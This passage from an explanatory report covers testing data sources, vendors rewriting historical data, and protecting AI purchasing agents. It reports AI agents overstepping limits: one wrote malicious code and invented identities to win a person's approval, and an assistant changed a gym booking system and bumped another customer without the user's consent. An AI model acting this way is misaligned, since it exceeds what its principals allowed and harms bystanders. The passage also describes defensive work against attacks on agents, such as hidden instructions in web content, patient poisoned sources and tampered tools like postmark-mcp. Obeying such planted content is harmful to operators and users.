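There are few figures on how often AI agents take unsanctioned actions. AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs (about 8% of runs). In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a person to approve it. Tests of this kind don't give a rate for everyday use.

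AI personal assistants have also broken rules. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), cites a news report about an assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The user had wanted a place in a class but hadn't approved either step.

### What permission checks add to an agent's safety

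Permission checks mainly serve to protect the operator from legal claims and to protect other people from the agent. For the second purpose, the operator needs limits that the agent can't override. A list of approved websites would not have been enough in the Medicare case, because the agent got in through the public reporting page of a statistics site that an operator could reasonably have approved. The operator would also have had to restrict what the agent could send, for example to a fixed set of report requests, and make it stop after the first refusal.

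These checks can also make bad data somewhat less likely. A licensed source has a known owner with something to lose, so an attacker can't create one as easily as a web page. A vendor that misleads its suppliers, as App Annie did, may well mislead its customers about its data too.

Permission to use a page doesn't make its content true or safe for an agent to read. A supplier can allow agents on its site, comply with every privacy law, and still hide an instruction in its product descriptions.

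Obeying every restriction could leave an agent with less reliable evidence if large shops and newspapers block it while sellers who want to influence agents leave their pages open. Paying for licensed access to some of the blocked sources is a better remedy for the operator than ignoring the restrictions. The agent can also report which sources it could not read, so that a person can check them before placing a large order.

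## Testing data against known outcomes

A fund can know where a dataset came from, have the right to use it, and still lose money because the numbers are wrong. The most direct way to check the numbers is to compare them with ground truth, an outcome known independently of the data source. Card-spending data suits this method because listed retailers report their revenue every quarter. The fund uses the card data to forecast a retailer's revenue, then measures how far the forecast was from the reported figure.

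### From card records to a revenue forecast

The fund first has to work out which listed company received each payment, because the raw records don't contain standard company names. *Alternative Data in Investment Management* (Ekster and Kolm, 2020) gives the example of a purchase recorded as "Doritos Locos Taco". A keyword search would credit it to PepsiCo, which makes Doritos, but the item is sold by Taco Bell, which belongs to Yum! Brands. The mistake would make PepsiCo's sales look too high and Yum! Brands' too low. Even a correct list matching products to companies goes out of date as companies launch products and sell brands.

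Next, the fund corrects for changes in the panel, the group of cardholders in the data. Suppose a million cards spent $20 million at a retailer in one quarter, and a year later 1.2 million cards spent $22.8 million. Total spending rose by 14%, but spending per card fell from $20 to $19, or 5%. If the extra cards came from a bank that the vendor had just signed up, the 5% fall is the better guide to the retailer's sales.

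Dividing total spending by the number of cards is a rough correction, and a stricter one isn't always better. Aladangady, Duque Gabriel and Wix (2026), in *Measuring Consumption with Credit Card Data*, studied more than 350 million US credit cards that large banks report to the Federal Reserve. Total card spending usually grew faster than average spending per card because the number of cards was rising, and the average tracked official consumption well. When the comparison was limited to cards that appear in both years, spending was flat or falling in most periods, because much of the match with official figures came from cards entering and leaving the data. One likely reason is that people move their spending to new cards, so spending on an old card falls even when its owner buys as much as before. A fund therefore has to test its panel correction against outcomes as well.

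The fund then forecasts each past quarter using point-in-time data, meaning only the data it would have had at the time. This is a form of out-of-sample testing, which means fitting a model on one set of outcomes and scoring it on others. To forecast sales for January to March, the fund fits its model on quarters up to December, adds the card data that had arrived by early April, and fixes its forecast before comparing it with the sales the retailer reported in May. It then moves forward one quarter and repeats these steps.

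### Scoring four quarters

A common score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the misses regardless of direction:

mean absolute error = (|forecast₁ − reported₁| + … + |forecastₙ − reportedₙ|) / n

Many studies divide each miss by the reported figure and give the average as a percentage. The invented example below uses the same retailer, with figures in millions of dollars. The retailer's revenue was $500 million in the first quarter of the previous year, so a 5% fall gives a forecast of $475 million. The consensus is the average forecast of the Wall Street analysts who follow the company.

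| Quarter | Reported revenue | Card forecast | Miss | Consensus | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 475 | 5 | 490 | 10 |
| 2 | 500 | 512 | 12 | 504 | 4 |
| 3 | 510 | 504 | 6 | 522 | 12 |
| 4 | 600 | 609 | 9 | 590 | 10 |
| Mean absolute error | | | 8 | | 9 |

The card forecast has the smaller average error and beats the consensus in three of the four quarters. But a forecast with even odds of beating the consensus each quarter would do at least that well 31% of the time, so the fund needs many more quarters of data before it can rule out luck.

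The fund compares itself with the consensus because share prices already reflect what analysts expect. A dataset that predicts revenue to within 1% is worth little to a trader if the analysts do just as well. Even a dataset that beats the analysts may not be profitable. Ekster and Kolm cite a correlation of only 0.18 between revenue surprises and share price moves around earnings announcements. They estimate that an investor who knew every S&P 500 company's revenue in advance would profit on just 52% of trades.

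Data for a purchasing agent has to meet a lower standard. It only has to be accurate, because the agent doesn't need to know anything that other buyers don't.

### Results for card, hospital and satellite data

Ekster and Kolm's case study shows how much cleaning can matter. They used records of medical device purchases at 778 American hospitals, surgery centres and doctors' offices from 2015 to 2017. When they only added up and scaled the spending, their estimates of the manufacturers' revenue were off by 88% on average and by as much as 1,200%. Staff had typed entries in shorthand, such as "cath dlvr enveo coreviv" for a Medtronic catheter system, and every facility had gaps in its records. After Ekster and Kolm matched the entries to manufacturers, corrected implausible prices and filled the gaps with estimates, the average error fell to 2.6%.

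The 88% figure is a poor baseline, because no sensible fund would trade on uncleaned totals. It is more useful to compare 2.6% with the 7.5% average error of analysts who didn't have the data. Even that comparison may overstate the data's value, because three years contain only twelve quarterly reports per company, and the paper describes no test on quarters the revenue model had not already used. Ekster also works for a company that sells the kind of matching software the study relied on.

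Fleder and Shah (2020), in *Forecasting with Alternative Data*, tested their model on quarters they had held back. A hedge fund gave them card spending for 34 companies, but they didn't know what share of each company's sales the cards covered. According to MIT News' *Model beats Wall Street analysts in forecasting business financials*, their model treats a company's daily sales as an unknown number that changes slightly from day to day, and the card total as a noisy fraction of it. The daily numbers must add up to the sales in the company's quarterly reports, so the model can estimate the fraction. For example, if the cards recorded $2 million in a quarter when the company reported $200 million, they covered about 1% of sales.

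The model beat the consensus in 175 of 306 quarters, or 57.2%. If the two were equally good and the quarters independent, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time, so the edge is probably real. It is also small. The model's median error was 1.2%, compared with 1.3% for the consensus. The gap was wider on a measure that penalises large misses more heavily (2.7 against 3.2), so the card data may have helped most when analysts were badly wrong.

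Fleder and Shah also publish results for nine quarters at one company, where the model's average error was 9.1% and the analyst consensus's was 9.9%. The model's advantage comes from a single quarter, in which analysts missed by 18.2% and the model by 3.0%. Without that quarter, the consensus was more accurate, with an average error of 8.8% compared with the model's 9.8%.

Their test also relied on information that a real fund would not have had. They used leave-one-out testing, which hides one quarter and fits the model on all the others, including later ones. A forecast for a quarter in 2016 could therefore draw on what the company reported in 2017. The model's estimate of the cards' share of sales may have been better than anyone could have made in 2016, even though the hidden quarter's result was left out.

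Other forecasters report much higher success rates. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025) gives 81.7% to 83.9% for its own models and quotes 66% for a commercial forecaster. It adds that the rates are hard to compare because the earlier studies didn't disclose which companies they covered. Earnest Analytics, a vendor of card data, advertises "90% accuracy" in predicting earnings surprises. A buyer should ask how well a trivial rule would have done on the same companies. If 70% of them beat the consensus in the test period, always predicting a beat would have been right 70% of the time.

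The choice of test period can matter as much as the choice of companies. *The Use of Real Time Spending Sources for Economic Measurement* (Mallatt, 2025), a study from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, used several commercial card feeds to forecast the monthly growth of official consumer spending on goods. The baseline was a simple model that used only past official figures, as they stood in each month before later revisions. Its average error was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for a forecast from the payment company Fiserv's data. In calm periods, forecasts from card data were about as accurate as the baseline. Their advantage came in spring 2020, when the pandemic made past figures useless as a guide. A buyer who had tested the card data only on ordinary months would have found little reason to pay for it.

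Aladangady and colleagues found a similar problem in data that scored well overall. Growth in their Federal Reserve card data explained 92% of the variation in national consumption growth. Fiserv's data explained 41% over the period it covered, the consumer panel Numerator 56%, and Verisk's card data 84%. These figures measure how well two series move together, not how well one forecasts the other. For individual states, the Federal Reserve data explained 88% of the variation when ten years were pooled, but between 0% (in 2019) and 53% (in 2020) within single years. The data distinguished boom years from bad years much better than one state from another. A fund comparing two retailers' performance needs the second ability, so the pooled score would mislead it.

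Satellite counts of cars in retailers' car parks have passed a different kind of test, despite obvious flaws. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, studied 4.7 million daily observations of 67,078 stores of 44 American retailers, from 2011 to 2017. The satellites covered 58% of a typical retailer's stores and passed over only between late morning and early afternoon. They couldn't see into underground car parks, and clouds and trees hid some of the others. The researchers corrected for changes in the panel themselves, by including in each quarter's comparison only stores that the satellites had also photographed a year earlier.

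Despite the gaps, the counts predicted which retailers would do well. In the three days around an earnings report, shares of retailers whose car parks had been unusually full beat the market by 1.6%, while shares of those with unusually empty car parks trailed it by nearly 3%. A fund that rejected the data for its visible defects would have missed this, which is a good reason to test a dataset against known outcomes as well as inspect how the vendor collects it.

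### Why a good backtest can mislead

Alpha Architect's *Consumer Spending and the Cross Section of Stock Returns* (2022) summarises a backtest in which a strategy based on card transactions returned 16% a year after trading costs. Before paying for such data, a fund has to consider how many other datasets somebody tried first, because testing enough of them can produce a high return by chance.

Suppose a fund tests 100 worthless datasets at the 5% level, so each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. About five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If the fund's researchers bring only the passing results to the investment meeting, each will look like a discovery.

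In practice some datasets are useful. Suppose that 10% of them are, and that the test has 80% power, which means that a useful dataset passes 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 datasets:

- 100 are useful, and 80 of them pass
- 900 are worthless, and 45 of them pass

So 80 of the 125 datasets that pass are useful (64%), and the other 45 are worthless, although every test was done correctly. If only 2% of the datasets tested were useful, the useful share of those that pass would fall to about 25%. Nobody knows the true percentage. Man Group evaluated more than 220 datasets in 2025. At that volume, if 10% were useful, about ten worthless ones would pass such a test each year.

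Repeating the test on fresh data removes most of the remaining worthless datasets. If the fund runs a second, independent test on the 125 datasets that passed the first, 64 useful datasets and about two worthless ones pass, so roughly 97% of those remaining are useful. However, the two tests together reject 36 of the 100 useful datasets, and the fund has to wait for new outcomes or set some old ones aside at the start.

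Researchers can also test one dataset many times, trying different delays, groups of retailers and panel corrections until something works. With ten independent attempts, a worthless dataset has a 40% chance of passing at least once. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that fairly few attempts are enough to produce high simulated performance. It also notes that analysts and academics rarely report how many attempts they made, so a buyer can't judge the result.

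*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading strategies with at least six months of later performance. The strategies came from Quantopian, a website where people wrote and tested their own strategies, and where the researchers worked. The Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk), the usual measure of a backtest's quality, explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest. A machine learning model that used many features of each backtest explained only 17% of the variation.

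The study covered trading strategies rather than purchased datasets, and six months is a short, noisy period to judge a strategy. A revenue forecast based on card spending should hold up better, because card spending is obviously connected to sales. But the study is strong evidence against choosing between products by the size of their backtested returns.

A real advantage can also disappear once competitors buy the same data. Bonelli and Foucault (2024), in *Displaced by Big Data?*, found that once satellite car counts for a retailer went on sale, mutual fund managers became worse at picking that retailer's shares, and the share price began to reflect more information before earnings reports. Katona and colleagues also found that prices became more informative, but only gradually. The car counts were presumably as accurate as before. A fund therefore has to keep checking that the data is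 still profitable as well as correct, while the operator of a purchasing agent can concentrate on correctness.

### Scoring an agent's sources

An operator can test an agent's sources the same way, by asking each one questions whose answers the operator already knows and recording the results. For the box-buying agent, past orders provide many of the questions. The operator knows what a supplier promised on its site in March, when the boxes arrived, and whether the invoice matched the quoted price.

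The number of checks limits how much a clean record can establish. If a source gives wrong answers at a rate p, independently each time, the chance that it passes n checks without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p ≈ 3/n

If n checks find no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below an upper limit of about 3/n. That limit is 10% after 30 checks and 1% after about 300. If one check finds an error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs roughly 475 checks in total to bring it down to 1%.

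Few sources will ever have 300 known outcomes. A retailer reports four times a year, so it would take 75 years to produce that many. Fleder and Shah reached 306 only by pooling 34 companies. The pooled result is an average, so it may hide a company that the card data covers badly. Pooled checks also may not be independent, because one mistake in a price template can make 300 answers wrong at once.

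Multiple testing is a problem with sources too, because some will pass every check by chance. If an operator puts 1,000 websites through 300 checks each, and each site is wrong 1% of the time, about 49 will finish with a clean record. An attacker can exploit this. The Economist's *False hope* (2015) describes a scam in which a promoter sends share tips to 100,000 people, telling half of them that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall. Each week the promoter keeps only the recipients who got the correct tip. After ten weeks, about 98 people have seen ten correct predictions in a row. An attacker could similarly set up 1,000 websites that forecast cardboard prices, delete those that were wrong, and leave the agent to find one that remains. To prevent this, the operator has to start the record when it first finds the site and ignore any history the site publishes about itself.

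Once an operator has scored its sources, software can use the scores to choose what the agent reads. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each retrieved document's similarity to the question by its source's reliability score. A planted page with a similarity of 0.95 from a source scored 0.4 would get 0.38, while an honest page with a similarity of 0.60 from a source scored 0.9 would get 0.54 and move ahead of it. The system can also update the scores after each query. The paper calls the method intentionally simple and describes its contribution as measuring where the method helps and where it fails.

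Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, use scores to settle disagreements. Their system gets a separate answer from each source and adds up the weights behind each answer. With N sources, a source that is right a share w of the time gets this weight:

v = N × w − 1

With five sources, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 3.5, and one that is right 30% of the time has a weight of 0.5. If three of the weaker sources agree on a wrong answer, their combined weight is only 1.5, so the reliable source outweighs them, though it would lose an ordinary vote three to one. A source that is right less than a fifth of the time gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

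In tests where sources differed in quality, the method did better than systems that ignored reliability. It estimates reliability scores from how well the sources agree with one another, so it doesn't need an answer key. But the estimates rest on 200 questions, and each simulated source had relevant documents for only about 60% of them, or about 120. A source that got all 120 right could still have a true error rate of up to 2.5%.

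A new source has no track record, so the operator has to choose its starting score. An attacker can exploit a high starting score by repeatedly opening new websites, but a low one will lead the agent to ignore a cheap new supplier, which then never gets the orders it needs to improve its score. The operator could allow a few small trial orders and accept any losses on them as the cost of learning about the supplier.

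### Whether checks predict real use

A record of past checks protects an agent only if the true outcomes eventually become known. The agent will learn delivery dates and invoice amounts, but usually not whether a supplier was the best available choice. It also learns nothing about how rejected suppliers would have performed, so if a directory's false complaint leads it to reject a good supplier, it will have no delivery record to check the complaint against.

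A reported outcome can also measure something slightly different from what the buyer cares about. *Extracting Consumer Demand* points out that a manufacturer's reported sales include goods still sitting in retailers' warehouses. Apple's revenue, for instance, included iPhones that the phone company Leap Wireless had committed to buy, although Leap warned in 2013 that its customers wanted far fewer. Card data that correctly showed weak demand would have matched that revenue poorly.

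The checks also have to resemble the questions that the agent will ask. A website that is right about every capital city may still be wrong about this week's price of cardboard. Ekster and Kolm dealt with this problem when they tested their method for filling gaps in the hospital data. They hid known values and measured how well the method restored them. Values hidden at random were on average 1.6 months from the nearest real record, while the real gaps averaged 3.8 months, which made the random test too easy. Ekster and Kolm therefore hid values as isolated as the real gaps and measured an error of 6.1%.

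An operator can test a data source realistically by scoring its answers once the outcomes are known. For example, when the agent asks for a delivery date, the software stores the answer, and the operator scores it when the boxes arrive. The test then uses the same kind of question as the agent's work, but the agent has to act for weeks before the scores are informative.

Different kinds of questions also need separate scores. A supplier's website may be reliable about its own prices and unreliable about its competitors, and a forum's average score is of little use if a thousand people write there. Hwang and colleagues leave the definition of a source open, so it can be a whole news site or a single social media account. Narrower definitions make the scores more relevant but leave fewer checks for each one. Showing that one website's error rate is below 1% for each of five kinds of questions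 would take about 1,500 checks that find no errors.

Old checks lose value too, because a website can change owners and a vendor can lose one of its banks. An operator who counts only the last three months and receives two outcomes a week has about 26 checks. Even if none of them finds an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%.

### A source that is honest until it matters

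These calculations assume that a source is no more likely to be wrong on an important question than on a trivial one. That assumption is reasonable for a broken thermometer, but not for someone who wants to cheat.

Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent uses an online directory of suppliers' prices and bank details. The directory passes 300 checks without an error, so the agent's operator concludes that its error rate is below 1%. The agent then looks up where to send £50,000 for a large order, and the directory's owner supplies the number of their own account. The directory has now been wrong once in 301 answers, a rate of 0.33%, so the operator's estimate was correct, but the manufacturer has lost £50,000. If the errors had been random, a 1% error rate would have meant an expected loss of £500 on that order.

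More checks of the same kind wouldn't have helped. After 3,000 clean answers the limit falls to 0.1%, but the owner can wait until answer 3,001 to give a false one. The longer record may even make things worse if the operator then trusts the directory with larger payments. Giving correct answers takes the owner almost no effort, because anyone can copy correct prices from the suppliers' own sites.

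The simulated attackers in Hwang and colleagues' experiments were much easier to catch than a patient attacker would be. In the harshest setting, unreliable sources were right 10% of the time and good ones 90%, regardless of the question. A handful of checks can identify a source that unreliable, but a patient attacker would look exactly like a good source until it cheated. The results are therefore good evidence that reliability scores help against careless sources, but weak evidence that they help against strategic ones.

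An operator can make cheating riskier by hiding checks among important requests. Suppose a share c of the agent's apparent £50,000 orders are decoys for which the operator already knows the correct bank details. If the data source's owner can't tell which orders are real and lies about one at random, the chance that the order is real is 1 − c. With one decoy for every real order, the owner still succeeds half the time. Reducing that to 5% takes 19 decoys per real order, which might be practical for price lookups but would soon annoy a human supplier who has to prepare quotes.

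Decoys also fail if the owner can recognise them, for example because they come from a different account or never lead to a purchase. And they don't work when someone other than the source falsifies the data, as with the tampering with the Paris airport sensor. There can also be misconduct behind accurate data, as there was with App Annie's estimates.

A cap on the payments one source can trigger works better here, because it limits the loss no matter how good the directory's record is. For payments above the cap, the software could require the supplier to confirm its bank details through a separate channel.

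Even under such a cap, the score is useful for removing sources that are often wrong, and it gives an honest business a record worth protecting. How much that record deters cheating depends on what its owner would lose. A data vendor caught lying could lose years of subscriptions, while the owner of an anonymous directory can open another under a new name.

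## Detecting changes to data already delivered

A source's track record means little if someone has since changed its past data. Vendors change old data, often for good reasons, and a buyer who keeps only the latest version can't detect the changes.

### Two dates for every fact

Each figure in a dataset has a date it describes and a date when someone recorded it. In this invented example, a vendor revises its figure for card spending at a retailer twice, first because some transactions arrived late and then because the vendor found a mistake.

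| Period described | Date recorded | Card spending |
|---|---|---|
| March | 3 April | $20.0 million |
| March | 12 May | $21.4 million |
| March | 9 November | $22.1 million |

Point-in-time data keeps all three rows, while an ordinary database overwrites the old figure and keeps only the last. A fund that simulates a trade on 15 April needs the $20.0 million, even though it was wrong, because a real trader would have seen that figure. For a decision on date t about period p, the right figure is:

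x(p, t) = the latest figure for p that the vendor had recorded by t

A backtest that instead uses the November figure has look-ahead bias, meaning it relies on information nobody had at the time of the simulated decision. The bias is worst when a vendor revises its estimates after seeing the outcome. If the retailer reports its sales in May and the vendor then adjusts its March estimate to match, the backtest will make the card data look more predictive than it was.

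### Seven copies of one database

I/B/E/S is a widely used database of Wall Street analysts' forecasts and share recommendations. An analyst's rating of a share on a given day is a historical fact, so its record should not change. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston tested this in *Rewriting History* (2008), using seven copies of the full US recommendations history downloaded roughly once a year between 2000 and 2007. They matched records by broker, company and date, and compared each copy with the next over the period that both covered. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records differed from one download to the next.

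| Kind of change | What happened to the record | Total over six comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | The rating changed, for example from "buy" to "hold" | 15,825 |
| Deletion | The record disappeared | 131,417 |
| Addition | A record with an old date appeared | 74,218 |
| Anonymisation | The analyst's name disappeared | 23,838 |

One missing record can also change the meaning of the next. If an analyst rated a share "buy", then "hold", then "buy" again, the last rating is an upgrade. Without the "hold", it looks like a repeat of the first. Ljungqvist and colleagues compared the earlier copies with a corrected version of the 2007 copy and found that 16.1% to 34.6% of trading signals like this upgrade differed.

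Measured returns changed too. In the corrected data, shares rose by an average of 3.02% in the three days around an upgrade, compared with 2.30% in the 2004 copy. They fell by 4.72% around a downgrade, compared with 3.79%. The 2004 copy therefore understated the value of analysts' opinions. But other errors made trading on changes in analysts' average recommendation before 2001 look 7.1% to 7.8% more profitable in the 2003, 2004 and 2005 copies than in the corrected data.

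The three main tests mostly gave results in the same direction whichever copy of the data the researchers used. A fund would probably have judged correctly whether a signal worked but misjudged how well it worked, which can still be an expensive mistake after trading costs.

### How old ratings disappeared

The first version of the paper, from 2006, caused a scandal. Klein (2006), in *Rewriting History?*, described it as evidence that nearly 20,000 records had been manipulated to make analysts look better. The vendor, Thomson Financial, blamed technical glitches and said the researchers had used the wrong data tapes, according to the blog post *More on I/B/E/S Revisions* (2007). The researchers withdrew the paper after Thomson supplied new information, according to WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data*. They republished it in February 2007 and stood by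 their conclusions, according to *Are Some Stock Analysts Rewriting History?* (2007).

Thomson then investigated, and in May 2007 it began telling selected clients that tens of thousands of historical recommendations had been accidentally added, dropped or altered. Clients had to ask for this guidance and sign a non-disclosure agreement to get it.

Most of the deletions and additions came from edits to a translation table, which Thomson used to convert each broker's wording to a five-point scale. When a broker changed "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk sometimes typed the new wording over the old entry instead of adding a line. The next time Thomson exported the database, the software could no longer convert "market perform", so it dropped every old rating with that wording. If another clerk later put the entry back, the ratings returned. In September 2001 the database lost all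 1,716 of one broker's "market perform" ratings this way. Thomson restored them in November 2002, apparently without telling subscribers, and didn't find the cause until 2007.

The names went missing because Thomson tidied its records of which analyst covered which company in 2003, and some old ratings lost their link to a person. Most alterations came from brokers that had adopted simpler rating scales and asked Thomson to restate their past ratings to match. Thomson estimated that about 20% of the alterations between 2002 and 2004 were its own mistakes in carrying out these requests.

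This account comes from the company at fault, but it fits the evidence fairly well. The changes looked suspicious in 2006 because they weren't random, but an innocent mistake can also produce non-random changes. A clerk who overwrites one line of the table removes a whole level of a broker's ratings at once, which can make that broker's history look much more negative or positive. When Ljungqvist and colleagues published the paper in the *Journal of Finance* in 2009, its abstract still described the changes as non-random but didn't mention manipulation.

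I/B/E/S kept changing after Thomson's clean-up. *Analysts’ annual earnings forecasts and changes to the I/B/E/S database* (2021) compared the 2009 and 2015 versions of the individual earnings forecasts over the same period. The forecasts in the newer version were more accurate and less biased, and using that version changed the measured effects of analyst experience and broker size on accuracy by more than 30%. A separate file of summary figures had barely changed, so a fund's exposure to these changes depends on which file it buys.

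### Refinitiv's rewritten scores

Refinitiv, a successor to Thomson's data business, sells scores from 0 to 100 for companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. In April 2020 it announced a new scoring method and applied it to past years as well. Companies that disclosed nothing on some yes-or-no items had previously received half marks for them, but now received zero. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared copies of the data from September 2018 and September 2020. For the same companies in 2011 to 2017, the median score was 18% lower in the later copy, and only 70% of the top tenth in one copy was also in the top tenth in the other.

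The rewriting created a link between scores and share returns. Companies with high environmental and social scores in the 2018 copy did not go on to earn higher returns, but in the 2020 copy, a score one standard deviation higher went with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. No investor could have earned that extra return by following the scores, because the rewritten scores didn't exist yet. Berg and colleagues point out that even the 2018 copy has some look-ahead bias, because Refinitiv had filled in part of its history after the fact.

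They then compared downloads from 9 February and 23 March 2021. Between the two dates, 86% of the historical scores changed, although only 6% had any change in their underlying raw data items. Refinitiv had announced no new method in that time. The changes came mainly from how Refinitiv combined the raw data, and most were small. Scores changed as far back as 2011, although the company had told subscribers that month that it would not change scores more than five years old.

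Berg and colleagues suspect a commercial motive. Investors pay for ESG scores and prefer those that predict returns, so a vendor gains if its historical scores are strongly linked to returns. The 2020 rewriting tended to raise companies' environmental and social scores for years in which their shares had done well. Changes in weighting are also harder for outsiders to check than changes in data such as a company's reported emissions.

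Refinitiv called the claim that it had acted in secret "patently false". It told Wealth Professional (*Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*) that it had discussed the new method with clients since 2019 and announced it in a press release. That is a fair defence of the 2020 change, which Berg and colleagues agree was public, but it doesn't explain the changes in early 2021.

Many of those changes may have an innocent explanation. The scores are percentile ranks, so new data on one company can slightly move the scores of others. The evidence of a motive in 2020 is also circumstantial. For example, the new method penalised companies that disclosed little, and companies that were doing well may have disclosed more. But a fund that backtested on the rewritten scores would have been misled whatever the motive. In January 2021 Refinitiv began to sell point-in-time ESG data as an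 additional subscription.

### Telling a correction from a cover-up

An old figure may change because the vendor found a better one, because somebody made a mistake, or because the new figure makes the product look good. Refinitiv's carbon data probably contains many honest corrections. Between November 2019 and February 2021, total direct emissions for 2011 to 2017 rose by 27%, mainly because Refinitiv added missing figures. At Thomson, careless clerks made mistakes. A vendor would be making its product look good if it moved its old forecasts closer to the known results before showing them to a new customer.

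In all three cases, the buyer sees only that an old number has changed. Greater accuracy doesn't show which case applies either. The newer I/B/E/S forecasts are more accurate, but that could result from a careful clean-up or from somebody adjusting the forecasts with hindsight.

A fund can learn more by checking the forecasts that the vendor delivers after the change, which should also improve if the new method really is better. Suppose a vendor's average error for past quarters was 6% in the original data and is 3% in the rewritten history. If the average error over the next eight quarters is about 3%, the improvement is probably real. If it is still 6%, the vendor probably used hindsight, knowingly or not, when it rewrote the history. However, the fund has to wait two years to find out.

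Whether to use a correction can also depend on the task. A purchasing agent needs a supplier's corrected address, while a backtest needs the original figures, including any errors.

### Saving and comparing copies

A buyer doesn't need the vendor's cooperation to detect changes. It can do the following:

1. Save each delivery as a dated copy that nobody can edit, including the column names and notes.
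2. Compute a hash of the copy and store it separately.
3. When the next delivery arrives, match its records with the old ones, using something stable such as broker, company and date. Compare only the period that both deliveries cover.
4. Sort the differences into additions, deletions, alterations and changed labels, and mark the ones that the vendor announced.
5. Run the backtest on both copies and see how much the result moves.

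The hash shows quickly whether anything in an old file changed, and the record-by-record comparison shows what changed. Both copies need the same formatting before they are hashed or compared. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a check that wrongly reported 34 of 781 stored texts as out of date because one program removed surrounding spaces before hashing and the other did not.

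A comparison of old and new copies should include the labels, because they can change what a number means. In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) compared federal health datasets with older copies in the Internet Archive. They found substantial changes in 114 of 232 datasets, and only 15 of the 114 recorded the change, according to the passage quoted in *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025). In 106 datasets, somebody had replaced the word "gender" with "sex", probably to comply with a presidential order. If people had answered a question about gender, a column now labelled "sex" misdescribes their answers even if the numbers haven't changed.

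The Lancet study could detect changes only in datasets with an archived earlier version. *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (The Journalist's Resource, 2025) explains that many datasets had no such version, so nobody could check them. The researchers also compared only words, and Euronews (2025) noted that it was unclear whether any numbers had changed.

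### Tools altered after approval

An AI agent's operator faces the same problem with software. *ETDI* (2025) defines a "rug pull" as a malicious change that a provider makes to a tool the user has already approved. The tool keeps its name, and sometimes its version number, so the user gets no new approval request.

The connector postmark-mcp, published by an independent developer, let agents send email through the Postmark service. For fifteen versions it did only what it advertised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reported 1,500 downloads a week. The developer used his real name and had a long list of legitimate projects, according to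 Koi Security, the company that found the change, so vetting him at the start would probably have raised no concern.

Attackers also target trusted packages that were not built for agents. In August 2026, Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks of this kind on open-source software (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

The usual defence is pinning, which means setting the agent's software to use only the exact version that somebody reviewed. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept the extra line out. But the software also has to check that it received the version it requested. In September 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never verified that the code they installed matched it (Trent, 2026,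 *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*).

Most changes to tools are ordinary maintenance. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public registry for the connector standard MCP. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or web address. In 40.6% the change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed but the names did not. About 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

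An operator who wants an alert for every change needs to know how many to expect. Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days and found that about 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Three-quarters of those observed for long enough never changed. An operator with 50 typical tools would therefore see changes in about six of them each month, which one person can review. An alert whenever a hash changes works better than checking only the tools that changed most in the past, which would save little work and miss many changes. When Bharti tested this selective checking with a budget of 5% of the registry, it caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed.

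Neither study could detect changes in the tools, because the registry doesn't record the definitions that describe to an agent what each tool does and which inputs it takes. The operator has to save those definitions when the agent connects. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists common changes, such as a reworded description, a new optional input or the removal of a tool, and the operator can use this list to sort the alerts. A new optional input may need only a quick look, but a reworded description deserves a careful reading because the agent's model also receives it as input.

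A tool's behaviour can change even when its definition does not. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly sent the same queries to 59 real tools over eleven weeks, and seven began to give different responses although their version numbers were fixed. To detect such changes, the ProbeID system records a tool's responses to a set of test queries when an operator approves the tool. Later it secretly picks some of those queries, sends them again and compares the new responses with the recorded ones. If no tool matches well enough, it selects none.

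In a trial with 16 tasks, altered tools corrupted the agent's work in 15 without ProbeID and in 9 with it. The agent's completion rate was the same, so an operator watching only that rate would not have noticed the corruption. Two altered tools always passed because none of the test queries triggered the changed behaviour.

Each kind of comparison leaves a different gap:

| What the operator compares | Example of what it catches | Example of what it misses |
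|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | A move to a new host | New code behind the same entry |
| Tool definition | A hidden instruction in the description | Different answers from the same definition |
| Installed code | The extra line in postmark-mcp | A change on a remote server that the code contacts |
| Responses to test queries | A tool that starts returning false prices | A tool that answers correctly and also copies emails elsewhere |

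### Fixed copies, public logs and replay

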